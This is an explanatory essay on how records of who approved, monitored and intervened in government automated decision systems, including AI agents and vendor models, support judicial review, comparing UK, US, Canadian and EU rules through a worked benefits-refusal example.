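# Records of who approved, monitored and intervened in government AI systems, and their use in judicial review

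## What judicial review is and why it needs records of automated decisions

In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. A person who has lost a welfare benefit or been refused a visa can ask a judge to examine how the responsible body reached its decision. A judge who finds a legal error will normally set the decision aside and leave the body to decide again, and the body may lawfully reach the same result.

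Public bodies increasingly reach such decisions through automated decision-making, which is the use of software, including AI, to make decisions about people or help officials make them. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice, gave British examples in *AI and Public Law* (2025). The Home Office has used a tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to pick which claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register of such tools, which held 55 entries in 2025 according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The true number is probably higher, since much of this activity "remains out of sight" (Kazim and Tomlinson, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, 2023).

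### The questions a reviewing court asks

The grounds of review differ from country to country, but most of them concern five questions: whether the body had the power to do what it did, whether the right person decided, whether that person considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the reasons were adequate, where the law required any.

The first question is about power, because a public body can do only what the law allows, and only for the purposes for which the power exists. Whether the right person made the decision is also an old question in English law. When Parliament gives a decision to a named official, that official may take advice but may not let someone else decide. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, judges made allowance for large government departments by letting a properly authorised civil servant act for the minister. Sales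 warned against assuming that the same latitude covers software.

Legislation determines what is relevant, either expressly or by implication. A related rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion. They may adopt a policy but must remain willing to listen to someone whose case does not fit it. Fairness requires an unbiased decision-maker and, usually, a chance for the affected person to put their side. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but some statutes require them, and judges often infer a duty where fairness calls for one.

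The court does not normally ask whether the decision was the best one available, and the same is true of American federal judges. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs them to set aside agency action that is unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious". *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that they may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but will overturn a decision if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or overlooked an important aspect of the problem. They also judge the decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, so they will not uphold it on a better argument that a government lawyer thinks of later. The Australian grounds for review overlap heavily with these. *The adequacy of judicial review* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) lists among them ignoring relevant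 material, relying on irrelevant material and failing to observe procedural fairness.

Engineers usually judge a fraud-scoring model by its accuracy, in which a reviewing court has no direct interest. A model that is right nineteen times in twenty can still lead to an unlawful refusal if, for example, nobody with legal authority took the decision. Accuracy does matter indirectly. Sales thought judges should ask whether the human decision-maker had considered how the system performed in live use, and how uncertain the causal link was between its inputs and its prediction.

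Judges answer these questions mostly from written evidence. English judicial review ordinarily involves no oral evidence and no general exchange of documents, so the court relies instead on the public body's duty of candour, its obligation to explain the relevant facts fully. Officials can partly reconstruct their own reasoning from memory, but they need a record to establish what a model returned for one applicant among thousands fourteen months earlier.

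### How much of the decision the software makes

Which of the court's questions is hardest depends on how far the automation goes.

In full automation, no person looks at the individual case. Sales called this "human-out-of-the-loop", and described a person who supervises the system without taking part in individual decisions as "over the loop". Both arrangements raise the questions of whether the body has the power to decide in this way and whether the output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian federal appeal court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision. According to Johnson and Harradine, the majority required both a mental process of deliberation and an outward expression of its result, and the letter lacked the mental process. The letter therefore fell outside the federal statute under which people seek review of administrative decisions.

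Taken at face value, *Pintarich* makes the most heavily automated outcomes the hardest for courts to review. Australian legislators are increasingly enacting provisions that deem a computer's output to be an official's decision, which may avoid that result. Huggins (2021) argued that both legal doctrine and regulation would have to change for people to keep contesting government decisions effectively.

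In decision support, an official takes the final step. For example, a caseworker sees a risk score, then grants or refuses the claim. The right person's name is on the decision, but it may be unclear whether that person actually made it. People tend to accept a system's output without checking it adequately, which is known as automation bias. Sales suggested that using such a system could be lawful if the official can show meaningful rather than token oversight, had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and considered all the relevant data.

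Under some laws, the standards for a decision depend on whether an official took part in it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies its stricter standards only to *solely* automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The paper defines automated decision-making more broadly, to include any automated process that produces information on which a person then bases a decision, even in part. The broader definition is the useful one for judicial review, since a judge can examine an official's decision whatever software contributed to it.

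In a newer arrangement, a language model summarises an applicant's file or drafts a refusal letter, rather than giving a score or recommendation, and an official reads the text before deciding. The closest legal analogy is advice from a colleague, which a decision-maker may accept so long as the adviser does not dictate the result. But if the summary leaves out a relevant doctor's letter, an official who read only the summary has not considered the letter, and the decision is open to challenge. A judge can discover the omission only if someone kept both the summary and the original file.

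### Accountability and the problem of many hands

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave "accountability" a narrow definition that has shaped much of the writing on algorithms. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because, without it, an official who gives information is only volunteering it. On this view, publishing a model's source code makes a government more transparent but does not make anyone accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the code or can act on what it finds.

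A court fits the definition well, since it can question a public body and strike down its actions. Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed legal standards.

Identifying who acted is difficult. Bovens discusses what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Staff also move on before their ideas take effect, or before anyone notices that they failed, which leaves an organisation acting on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

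Machine learning increases the number of people involved in a decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) traces the stages of developing and using a model. People frame the problem and assemble the data. Others may then choose a type of model, train many versions and select the one that scores best on some measure. Another group monitors the system once it is running. Any of them may be building on a model that a different company trained for general use, which also involved many people. A bias can enter with the dataset and grow during model selection.

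In a hypothetical case, a council wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit after a fraud alert. The legislators who wrote the benefit rules never thought about software. A manager bought the system because of the vendor's test results, which came from another council's residents. A data worker merged two address fields, so people who had recently moved looked as if they were claiming twice. The caseworker saw the alert and had forty more files waiting. Each of them can truthfully point to somebody else, and they can all point to the computer. Cooper and colleagues compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since both play a causal part but neither can bear moral blame. They were developing an argument that one of them, Helen Nissenbaum, first made in 1996.

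Bovens described several ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold responsible the whole organisation, only its head, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts often hold the whole organisation responsible, so the woman can bring her case against the council without having to identify who was at fault.

That settles whom to sue, but not whether the decision was lawful. Several of the court's questions about lawfulness concern particular people: who held the power, who used it, and what information that person had. Bateman (2020) observed in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that public law by default attributes legal responsibility for a statutory power to a human being. A council that cannot identify who exercised the power will have difficulty showing that the decision was lawful, even if nobody proposes to punish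 that person.

### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

Techniques that explain a model, for instance by showing which inputs raised an applicant's score, help less in judicial review than one might expect. Many researchers have looked to these techniques for accountability.

Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, combined English administrative law, data protection law and a technical account of machine learning to work out what judges and lawyers should ask about these systems. In a later summary of that work, they and their colleagues wrote that courts can review automated decisions without, "for the most part", needing to know how the model works. Cobbe and colleagues reason that judges have long reviewed opaque and complex human decisions by examining the process around them, and can do the same for software. To test whether a decision rested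 on relevant matters, a judge can look at the factors the designers selected, the data they trained the model on, the data someone entered for the claimant and the output the official relied on.

In the housing benefit example, an explanation of the fraud score might show that the woman's address history raised it. It would not show whether the council had the power to use a score for this purpose, or whether the manager had authority to approve the purchase. It also would not show that the caseworker never opened the file, or that a colleague had reported the address fault in March and received no reply.

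Sales gave opacity more weight. A system may be hard to understand because its owner conceals the workings to protect intellectual property, because the reader does not know code, or because the process is too complex for anyone to follow. Any of these kinds of opacity makes the rules on proper purposes and on reasons harder to apply, since it can hide both how and why a decision was reached. Sales expected that claimants might need the code itself and courts might have to hear rival experts under cross-examination, which is alien to traditional judicial review.

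This worry is probably most serious for discrimination. A model can use innocuous data as a proxy for something the law forbids officials to consider, and a list of inputs will not necessarily reveal this. Sales observed that bias may become detectable once a system has made enough decisions to show a pattern, and a claimant then needs a record of past outcomes. Cobbe's position on power, delegation and fettering looks right, and Sales came close to it. He expected the evidence in these cases to shift towards documents written during a system's design, and noted that such systems usually come with training manuals for staff. He also cited Cobbe's article in support of the view that courts may find automation unsuitable where a power calls for case-by-case discretion. A judge can reach that conclusion by reading the statute and the system's specification.

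Such documents exist only if somebody thought to write them. Cobbe and colleagues coined the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who build and run a system do not record its organisational side because it does not occur to them that anyone will need those records. As a remedy, they propose reviewability, a framework for keeping records at every stage.

Lawyers disagree about how well existing doctrine will handle automated decisions. Sales thought that in some respects judges already had "ready-made tools". The Law Commission, the statutory law reform body for England and Wales, was more pessimistic. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* quotes its view that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions. According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, it is still unclear whether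 a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a particular statutory function. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decision-making, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced a similar review. Unless legislators make new rules, judges will have to apply existing doctrine to whatever evidence public bodies have kept.

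Four kinds of record can supply that evidence. An approval record can prove who authorised a system, under what legal power, on what evidence and with what conditions. A decision log covers a single case and can prove what the software produced, what the official did with it and why. A monitoring record can prove what staff measured after the system went live and who saw the warnings. An intervention record can prove who paused, overrode or corrected the system, when and why.

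## How separate records are joined into a chain of responsibility

These four kinds of record usually come from different people and computer systems, at different times. A director signs the approval, case-management software writes the decision log, an analyst keeps monitoring results in a spreadsheet, and an engineer notes a shutdown in a support ticket. Even if all four are accurate, a claimant's lawyer may be unable to show that the approval covered the software that scored the claim. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same problem in banks and hospitals that use language models, where the details an investigator needs are often in configuration files, vendor documents and email threads that nobody has connected.

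Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the system version, data, people and authority that produced it. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the idea, and derives requirements for software from them. Besides a log of what the software did, Kroll requires evidence of how people built the system and for what purpose, good enough to explain why the system behaves as it does. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Kroll's conditions include a transparent design process and reproducibility, and the tools for meeting them include structured logs. Kroll also found gaps between what traceability requires and the tools practitioners have.

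Purpose is probably what a technical log is most likely to lack. A judge who asks whether a council used a power for its proper purpose needs to know why the council wanted the system, and that information is in a business case or minutes.

### What each stage should leave behind

The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues sets out who should record what. It divides automated decision-making into four stages and twelve steps, and assigns the work to three groups: managers, who decide to use a system and specify it; developers, who build it; and users, who make decisions with it.

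During commissioning, managers define the problem, assess the likely impact and buy whatever the body will not build itself. They should keep a statement of what the system will do and why the body needs it, along with any board minutes or consultants' reports that discuss it. The file should also include the impact assessment, the name of whoever carried it out and any changes that followed. From procurement, they should keep the tender, the contract, the checks on the supplier and the tests the product had to pass.

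Model building covers data collection, preparation, training and testing. Developers should record where the data came from and which alternatives they rejected, how they filled in missing values, and which measurable quantity they used as a stand-in for what they cared about. They should also keep the test results and record how they defined contested goals such as fairness. Critics of an American tool for predicting reoffending pointed out that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been rated medium or high risk. The tool's developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice no model can satisfy both definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to choose between them. Cobbe and colleagues want managers to document their approval of choices made at this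 stage.

Once the system is making or informing decisions, the record should include the operating manuals and staff training, the inputs and outputs for each case, the software version, the time, and what the official saw on the screen. It should also include any quality check, the letter to the claimant and any further process the decision triggered. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to depart from the written procedure. If a manual requires caseworkers to open every file, for example, only a record of use can show whether they did.

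The final stage, investigation, covers audits and disclosure. The body records why an audit took place, what it found and what changed afterwards. The body also records what information it released, to whom and on what legal basis.

Under the framework, officials should keep information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will demand an account, rather than record everything. A body that stores every keystroke creates a privacy risk and may make the important entry hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe how to build the records, so an office could follow the framework faithfully and still end up with separate, unlinked records.

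### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes making such a file a legal requirement in the United States. American courts normally review an agency's decision using the administrative record, which is the material its decision-makers considered. Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" with nine elements to that record whenever an agency adopts an AI system it will rely on to make rules or decide cases.

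The dossier would begin with the system's identity, scope and role in decisions. The agency would state whether the system advises or decides, whether a person reviews every output, only flagged ones or none, and whether reviewers use their discretion in practice. A section on data provenance would describe the training data and the data the system processes in operation, including known gaps. The agency would report error rates and other performance measures, broken down by population and type of case. The dossier would also cover stress testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the system fail. If the agency found a weakness it could not fix, it would have to explain why it went ahead anyway.

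The monitoring plan would describe how the agency will detect drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable, and how much drift triggers a review. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may handle long COVID badly. A section on explainability and traceability would describe what anyone can reconstruct about an individual decision and how reliable that reconstruction is. The change log would list each retraining, new data source or altered processing step, with the reason for it.

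The governance element would identify who owns the system, who can authorise changes, who reviews performance and where staff should report problems. The last element covers procurement and vendor constraints, such as the agency's right to audit the supplier. If a supplier claims trade secrecy, the agency would have to explain what information is missing and why.

The amount of documentation required would depend on the stakes, so a system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more than one that sorts the post. Caputo also proposes that an agency should have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain what it expects to happen if an update significantly alters the outcomes, the factors driving them, the effect on different groups or the basic design. This would keep the dossier from becoming out of date when the system's behaviour changes. If the system had been properly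 audited, courts would in return presume that the technical side of the agency's action was reasonable.

Caputo wants outsiders to be able to identify the official or institution responsible for an action, which the article calls "responsibility scrutability". The dossier only partly makes this possible. As Caputo describes it, the governance element shows who can authorise a change, but a court may need to know who authorised the change in effect when a decision was made. The dossier also describes the system rather than individual cases, so to use it, a claimant would need a decision log that identifies which version of the system, and therefore of the dossier, applied on the day.

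### The fields that do the joining

An investigator can join two records that contain the same identifier. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program based on this idea. Every event in their log carries a time, an actor and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. The log holds approvals and waivers of normal controls alongside technical events, and each approval or waiver has an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. An investigator can then filter the log by deployment and read in order what the engineers changed and who allowed it. An organisation could also require every deployment event to have an approval event covering it.

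That design suits a bank, but a public body also needs to record the legal source of its power. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "traceability of authority", the ability to trace a process and its outcome to legislation, delegated powers or policy. Andrews, writing mainly about Australia, observed that many government systems produce outputs without recording the rules or data behind them, so staff have to work through the case by hand when somebody challenges an output.

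The seven most important fields for judicial review are the case number, the system version, the approval number, the named person and their role, the source of that person's delegated authority, the time and the reason. Not every record needs all seven, since an approval record, unlike a decision log, does not need the case number. However, each record must share at least one identifier with the next.

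### Tracing one refused claim

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score claims for the risk that the claimant has understated their income. Version 3.2 scores 1,500 claims a week for eight weeks, or 12,000 in all. A monitoring alert comes at the end of week 5. The office suspends the software at the end of week 8, after another 4,500 claims have been scored.

On the Tuesday of week 7, a caseworker refuses a delivery driver's claim. His lawyer uses the case number on the refusal letter, 20718, to obtain the decision log. It shows that version 3.2 gave the claim a high score at 10.14 and that the caseworker, a decision officer, refused it at 10.25 because of undeclared income. The entry cites approval number A-17 and a paragraph of the office's scheme of delegation, the document that passes particular powers to the holders of particular posts. That paragraph lets decision officers refuse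 claims.

In Approval A-17, a two-page document, the director of benefits authorised version 3.2 for new claims, on condition that a caseworker check the income evidence before any refusal. The director dated it a week before the launch, gave test results as the reason, and cited another paragraph of the scheme of delegation. The scheme cites a section of the benefits statute. The lawyer has followed these references from the driver's letter to the approving director, and from there to the legislature.

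The version number and the time also link the claim to the office's other records. Searching the monitoring records for version 3.2 brings up the alert, and searching the intervention records brings up the suspension. The caseworker refused the claim after the alert but before the suspension, when the office already had a warning.

Now remove one field at a time, leaving the others in place.

| Field removed | What the lawyer can no longer establish from the records |
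|---|---|
| Case number | Which of the 12,000 scores belonged to the driver, and so what the caseworker had in front of her |
| System version | Whether the software that scored him was the software that the director approved, and whether the alert concerned it |
| Approval number | Which conditions applied, if the director signed more than one approval for version 3.2 |
| Named person and role | Whether somebody entitled to refuse the claim actually did so |
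| Source of delegated authority | Whether the director had power to approve the system, and the caseworker to refuse the claim |
| Time | Whether the refusal came before or after the alert, and whether the approval came before the launch |
| Reason | Whether the caseworker relied on the income evidence or only on the score |

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. The office can work out a missing version number from the time, provided it ran only one version that Tuesday. It can work out a missing approval number from the version if the director approved that version only once. If the office keeps its old schemes of delegation, anyone can look up the one in force in week 7. A missing name is harder to replace, because an entry under a shared login such as "Team 2" narrows the search only to the people who had the password. If nobody recorded the reason, the caseworker can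 only offer one from memory, months later and during a lawsuit. An office that cannot do everything at once should therefore start with the name and the reason, which somebody has to record when the decision is made.

### When the version number is wrong

A false link between records can do more damage than a missing one because people are less likely to notice it. Suppose that in week 3 a contractor rewrote the software's instructions but left the version label at 3.2. The director's approval and the driver's score would both still show version 3.2, although the director had never approved the software that produced the score.

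Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes between a label that people maintain by convention and a digest, a short code computed from the content itself. The digest changes whenever the content does, but a label can stay the same. In one software project that Azarang examined, the release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row, although every digest was correct. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, the tools it can use and its settings, so a reliable version field would need a digest of the whole combination.

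Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms that organisations use to deliver software or run models and agents, and found none that recorded such a digest by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 did record fixed version numbers, but behind pointers that someone can redirect to another version. An office that accepts these defaults will have a version field that looks more reliable than it is. The survey covered only default settings as vendors describe them, so an office could still compute its own digests.

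Azarang also sets out a check for the link between approval and deployment. The authorisation must cover what was deployed, have the right scope, come from somebody entitled to give it, and follow the evidence it relies on. An approval fails if it is dated two days before the test it relies on, even if the test was sound. The check is purely formal, so it cannot show whether the director read the test results.

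### Links that run outside the agency

A contractor may run the benefits office's software, having built the scoring tool on another company's general-purpose model. The chain of responsibility then passes through two businesses, each with its own numbering system and confidential information.

*Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in language models, shows that every organisation along the supply chain can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, often without the knowledge of organisations further along. If the model starts to treat one group worse, the office using it cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's or both together. The study uses the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on how far along the chain anyone can see. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a survey of nine model providers and seven hosting services. None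 of the providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in its documentation.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may hold back knowledge of a risk for commercial reasons, but may also not know that they created one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that they may also take responsibility only for the component they control and ignore harm elsewhere. In recruitment, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) found that the organisation with legal responsibility is often not the one with technical control. The benefits office is in that position because it must defend the refusal in court, but only the contractor knows what changed in week 3.

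The practical remedy is mostly contractual. Cobbe and colleagues say that a public body should be able to audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. They mention an Australian who could not find out how a rental subsidy had been calculated, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property in it. Caputo would also require audit rights, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

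Where a supplier will not hand over its logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a "signed pointer". The supplier publishes a digitally signed reference to an entry in its log, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a digest, and the office copies the reference into its records. An auditor can confirm that the supplier's entry exists and matches the office's record without reading the rest. This would expose the unannounced change in week 3 if the contractor had logged it honestly, but a court would still need the underlying document to read the new instructions.

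*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible. This seems right for public bodies too, because an affected person can sue the public body alone, and the body can pursue its contractor separately.

### AI agents that use an official's login

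An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for example by opening files, requesting documents and sending letters. If the caseworker lets an agent work under her own login, the log will wrongly list her as the named person for everything the agent does.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate their users in this way, and recommends explicit delegation instead. With explicit delegation, the access token that lets the agent into a system identifies both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. The entry for case 20718 would then show that an agent gathered the income evidence on the caseworker's behalf, and a judge could ask what the caseworker did herself.

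This works well for a single handover, but *AI Identity* (2026) reports that if the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, and that one to a third, no production system can establish who authorised the final action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that expire, cover only a defined scope and cannot be transferred to another agent. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that would look up an agent's authority before each transaction, in the same versioned register that governs human staff, then issue a single-use credential. A public body's scheme of delegation is already the beginning of such a register.

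However, engineers and lawyers mean different things by "delegation". A digital pass proves that the caseworker let the agent into the system, but not that the statute allowed her to hand over any part of the decision. Sales's warning about stretching the *Carltona* principle to software applies at least as strongly here. The authority field for an agent should therefore cite both the pass and the legal provision that permits the automation.

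### Whether a chain of records assigns responsibility

Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, objected that traceability lets an investigator tell who performed an action but does not give one party the means to call another to account. A complete chain might show that thirty people each did something small and reasonable, so the problem of many hands would remain despite the better records. Ojewale and colleagues concede part of this. Their audit trails establish the order of events, but people still have to decide what caused what and who was responsible.

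The objection is weaker in judicial review than elsewhere, because the court already serves as the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. If the scheme of delegation gave the director no power to approve the software, the driver's lawyer can argue that the approval was unlawful without proving that the director was careless. The seven fields include role and source of authority for this reason. These two fields record what a person was entitled to do, which an activity log leaves out.

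The objection is much stronger when the failure is an omission. For the three weeks between the alert and the suspension, the log may show only that an analyst opened the alert on the Monday of week 6. Nobody did anything further, so the log has no more entries and does not show whose job it was to act. To establish that, the chain of responsibility must also include a record, made in advance, of who had to respond to an alert and how quickly. The escalation pathways in Caputo's governance element would serve if they named a post and set a deadline.

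People may also change their behaviour once they know that others will read the record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it, and one described colleagues altering information in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit. The researchers recruited online across 21 countries and many industries, so the figures cannot show how common this is in government. Still, a benefits office that requires staff to enter a reason could easily collect thousands of entries that say only "evidence considered".

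Linked records offer some protection against this because no single person writes all of them. The caseworker can type a stock reason into case 20718, but the document system separately logs whether she opened the driver's income evidence in the eleven minutes before she refused his claim.

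## Recording who approved a deployment, and on what evidence

In the benefits-office example, the director signed the two-page Approval A-17 at the end of a longer process. Somebody had proposed the scoring software and assessed its risk, and other people had tested it and considered whom it might harm. A judge deciding whether the director had good grounds for signing will also need the papers from those earlier steps.

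### The steps of an approval

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) spells out these steps in its rules for US federal agencies. It is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. Suppose one of those agencies wants to buy the same scoring software.

Officials first decide whether the proposed use is high-impact, because M-25-21 reserves its main safeguards for high-impact AI. The term means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits and detecting fraudulent use of government services. An official who thinks a listed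 use does not meet the definition must document this in writing for the agency's chief AI officer.

If the vendor will not hand over the model, the agency can test it by sending test cases to the service and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor data and receiving the results. The second method relies on the vendor's account of its own product, so the file should record which method the agency used.

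The agency then completes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and notes any concerns. The agency must pass those concerns to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official signs.

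For a reviewing court, the signature and the reviewer's comments are probably the most valuable part of the file, because they show what a particular person knew and when. If the reviewer had warned that the software misreads delivery drivers' irregular income, the official could not easily say later that nobody had raised it. But the assessment does not have to state the legal power under which the agency will use the system, so an agency could comply fully with M-25-21 and still have no document linking the system to a statute.

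OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone responsible for the programme's results. The signatory may therefore be a middle manager, in which case the claimant's lawyer will need the delegation that authorised the manager to sign. The lawyer should not accept an "authorization to operate" in place of the signed risk acceptance, because it is a separate approval for information systems, mainly concerned with security, and does not show that anybody accepted the risk to claimants.

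M-25-21 has no heading for conditions like the income check in A-17. The nearest place to record one is the part of the assessment that describes planned measures to reduce harm.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies that they may go ahead, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. If a pilot was used to process a person's claim, this certificate may be the only record of approval.

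The last step is publication, mainly through an annual inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field in the inventory, and none of them holds the name or post of the official who accepted the risk. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency indicates from a menu whether it has completed an impact assessment and an independent review, but it need not publish either document. It may also remove the identification number from the public version, which makes an entry harder to match with other records or with the next year's inventory. A claimant can learn from the inventory that an approval file ought to exist, but must obtain the file some other way.

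### Canadian, European and British rules

Canada's federal rules apply more widely than the American ones because they cover software whether or not it counts as AI. As it stood in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covered any system, tool or statistical model that a department used to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme was responsible for completing the impact assessment and releasing the results before launch, unless the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, named someone else.

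The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system at one of several impact levels, and higher levels require more senior approval. When the Treasury Board issued the directive in 2019, systems at Levels I and II needed no special approval, those at Level III needed the deputy head's approval, and those at Level IV needed the Treasury Board's. An undated draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also sent systems at Level II and above to a government-wide review board. The department that wants the system answers the questions, so it has some influence over how senior the approver must be.

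Completing a form is also different from deciding that a system should go ahead. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) addressed this by proposing that the responsible official approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant modification to a system normally calls for a new assessment.

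Under the EU's AI Act, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and how it might harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body then notifies the national regulator of the results. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings, and may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

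The Act does not require a particular official to sign the assessment. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets a public body meet part of the duty by cross-referring to its data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work, but if someone later revises the data protection document, the cross-reference may lead a judge to text that the approving official never saw, so a careful body would cite a dated version.

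Since 2024, UK government policy has required central departments to publish an algorithmic transparency record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The record describes the tool, its data, its place in the decision and its risks, and gives the post of a "senior responsible owner". The policy does not require approval, so a department can publish a record without showing that anybody authorised the tool. The legal pressure to produce evidence before launch comes from data protection and equality law, which the *Bridges* case tested.

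| Rules | Who has to approve | What the public can learn about that person |
|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | An official who signs to accept the risk | Nothing from the inventory |
| Canada, Directive | A senior official, with higher approval for higher impact levels | The responsible post, from the directive itself |
| EU, AI Act | No specified official | The name of whoever registered the use, unless the entry is in the closed section |
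| UK, transparency records | No specified official | The post of the senior responsible owner |

None of these arrangements guarantees that an outsider can find the name of the person who approved a system.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the European duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that developers need and the creation of national regulators were both delayed. The European Union therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the systems that the Act lists by use, which include many in benefits, migration and policing. For systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

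The amended Act sets a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, in a paragraph about systems that were already on the market or in service before the main rules began. Apart from this deadline, such systems are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Cooley (2026), a law firm, lists the date as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities without mentioning this limit, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes it in similarly general terms.

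A council that buys a newly designed benefits system in 2028 must therefore comply at once. Another council that buys an unchanged product first sold in 2026 could apparently wait until August 2030, because the recitals apply the exemption to every unit of the same type and model. Anyone challenging a decision in 2029 will need to know when the product first went on sale, and the supplier may be the only one who knows.

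The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems and regulate their use, but not the section on registration. Since the duty to register applies only to high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

### How classification decides whether a record exists

Under M-25-21, a system that is not high-impact needs no impact assessment, independent review or signature. Software that only follows rules written by people is outside the memorandum's definition of AI. Whoever classifies a system therefore decides whether a court will later find an approval file.

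The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 entries in its 2025 AI inventory. *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop, found that only two were marked as high-impact, and neither was yet in use. The Department of Justice marked 36% of its entries as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs marked 59%. FedScoop did not conclude that HHS had misclassified anything. But the department's work obviously affects health and safety, and three systems that it had marked for extra safeguards a year earlier were still on the list without them.

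One of the three helps the office that looks after unaccompanied migrant children extract information about parents from separation notices. HHS acknowledged that this was a presumed high-impact use, but reasoned that the tool's output was not a principal basis for any decision because it only pulled data from scanned notices. This may be true, although an error in a parent's details could affect what an official does next. The other two were for reviewing nursing scholarship applications, and one would give essays a first score. HHS did not list either as presumed high-impact, so the inventory contains no reasons to examine.

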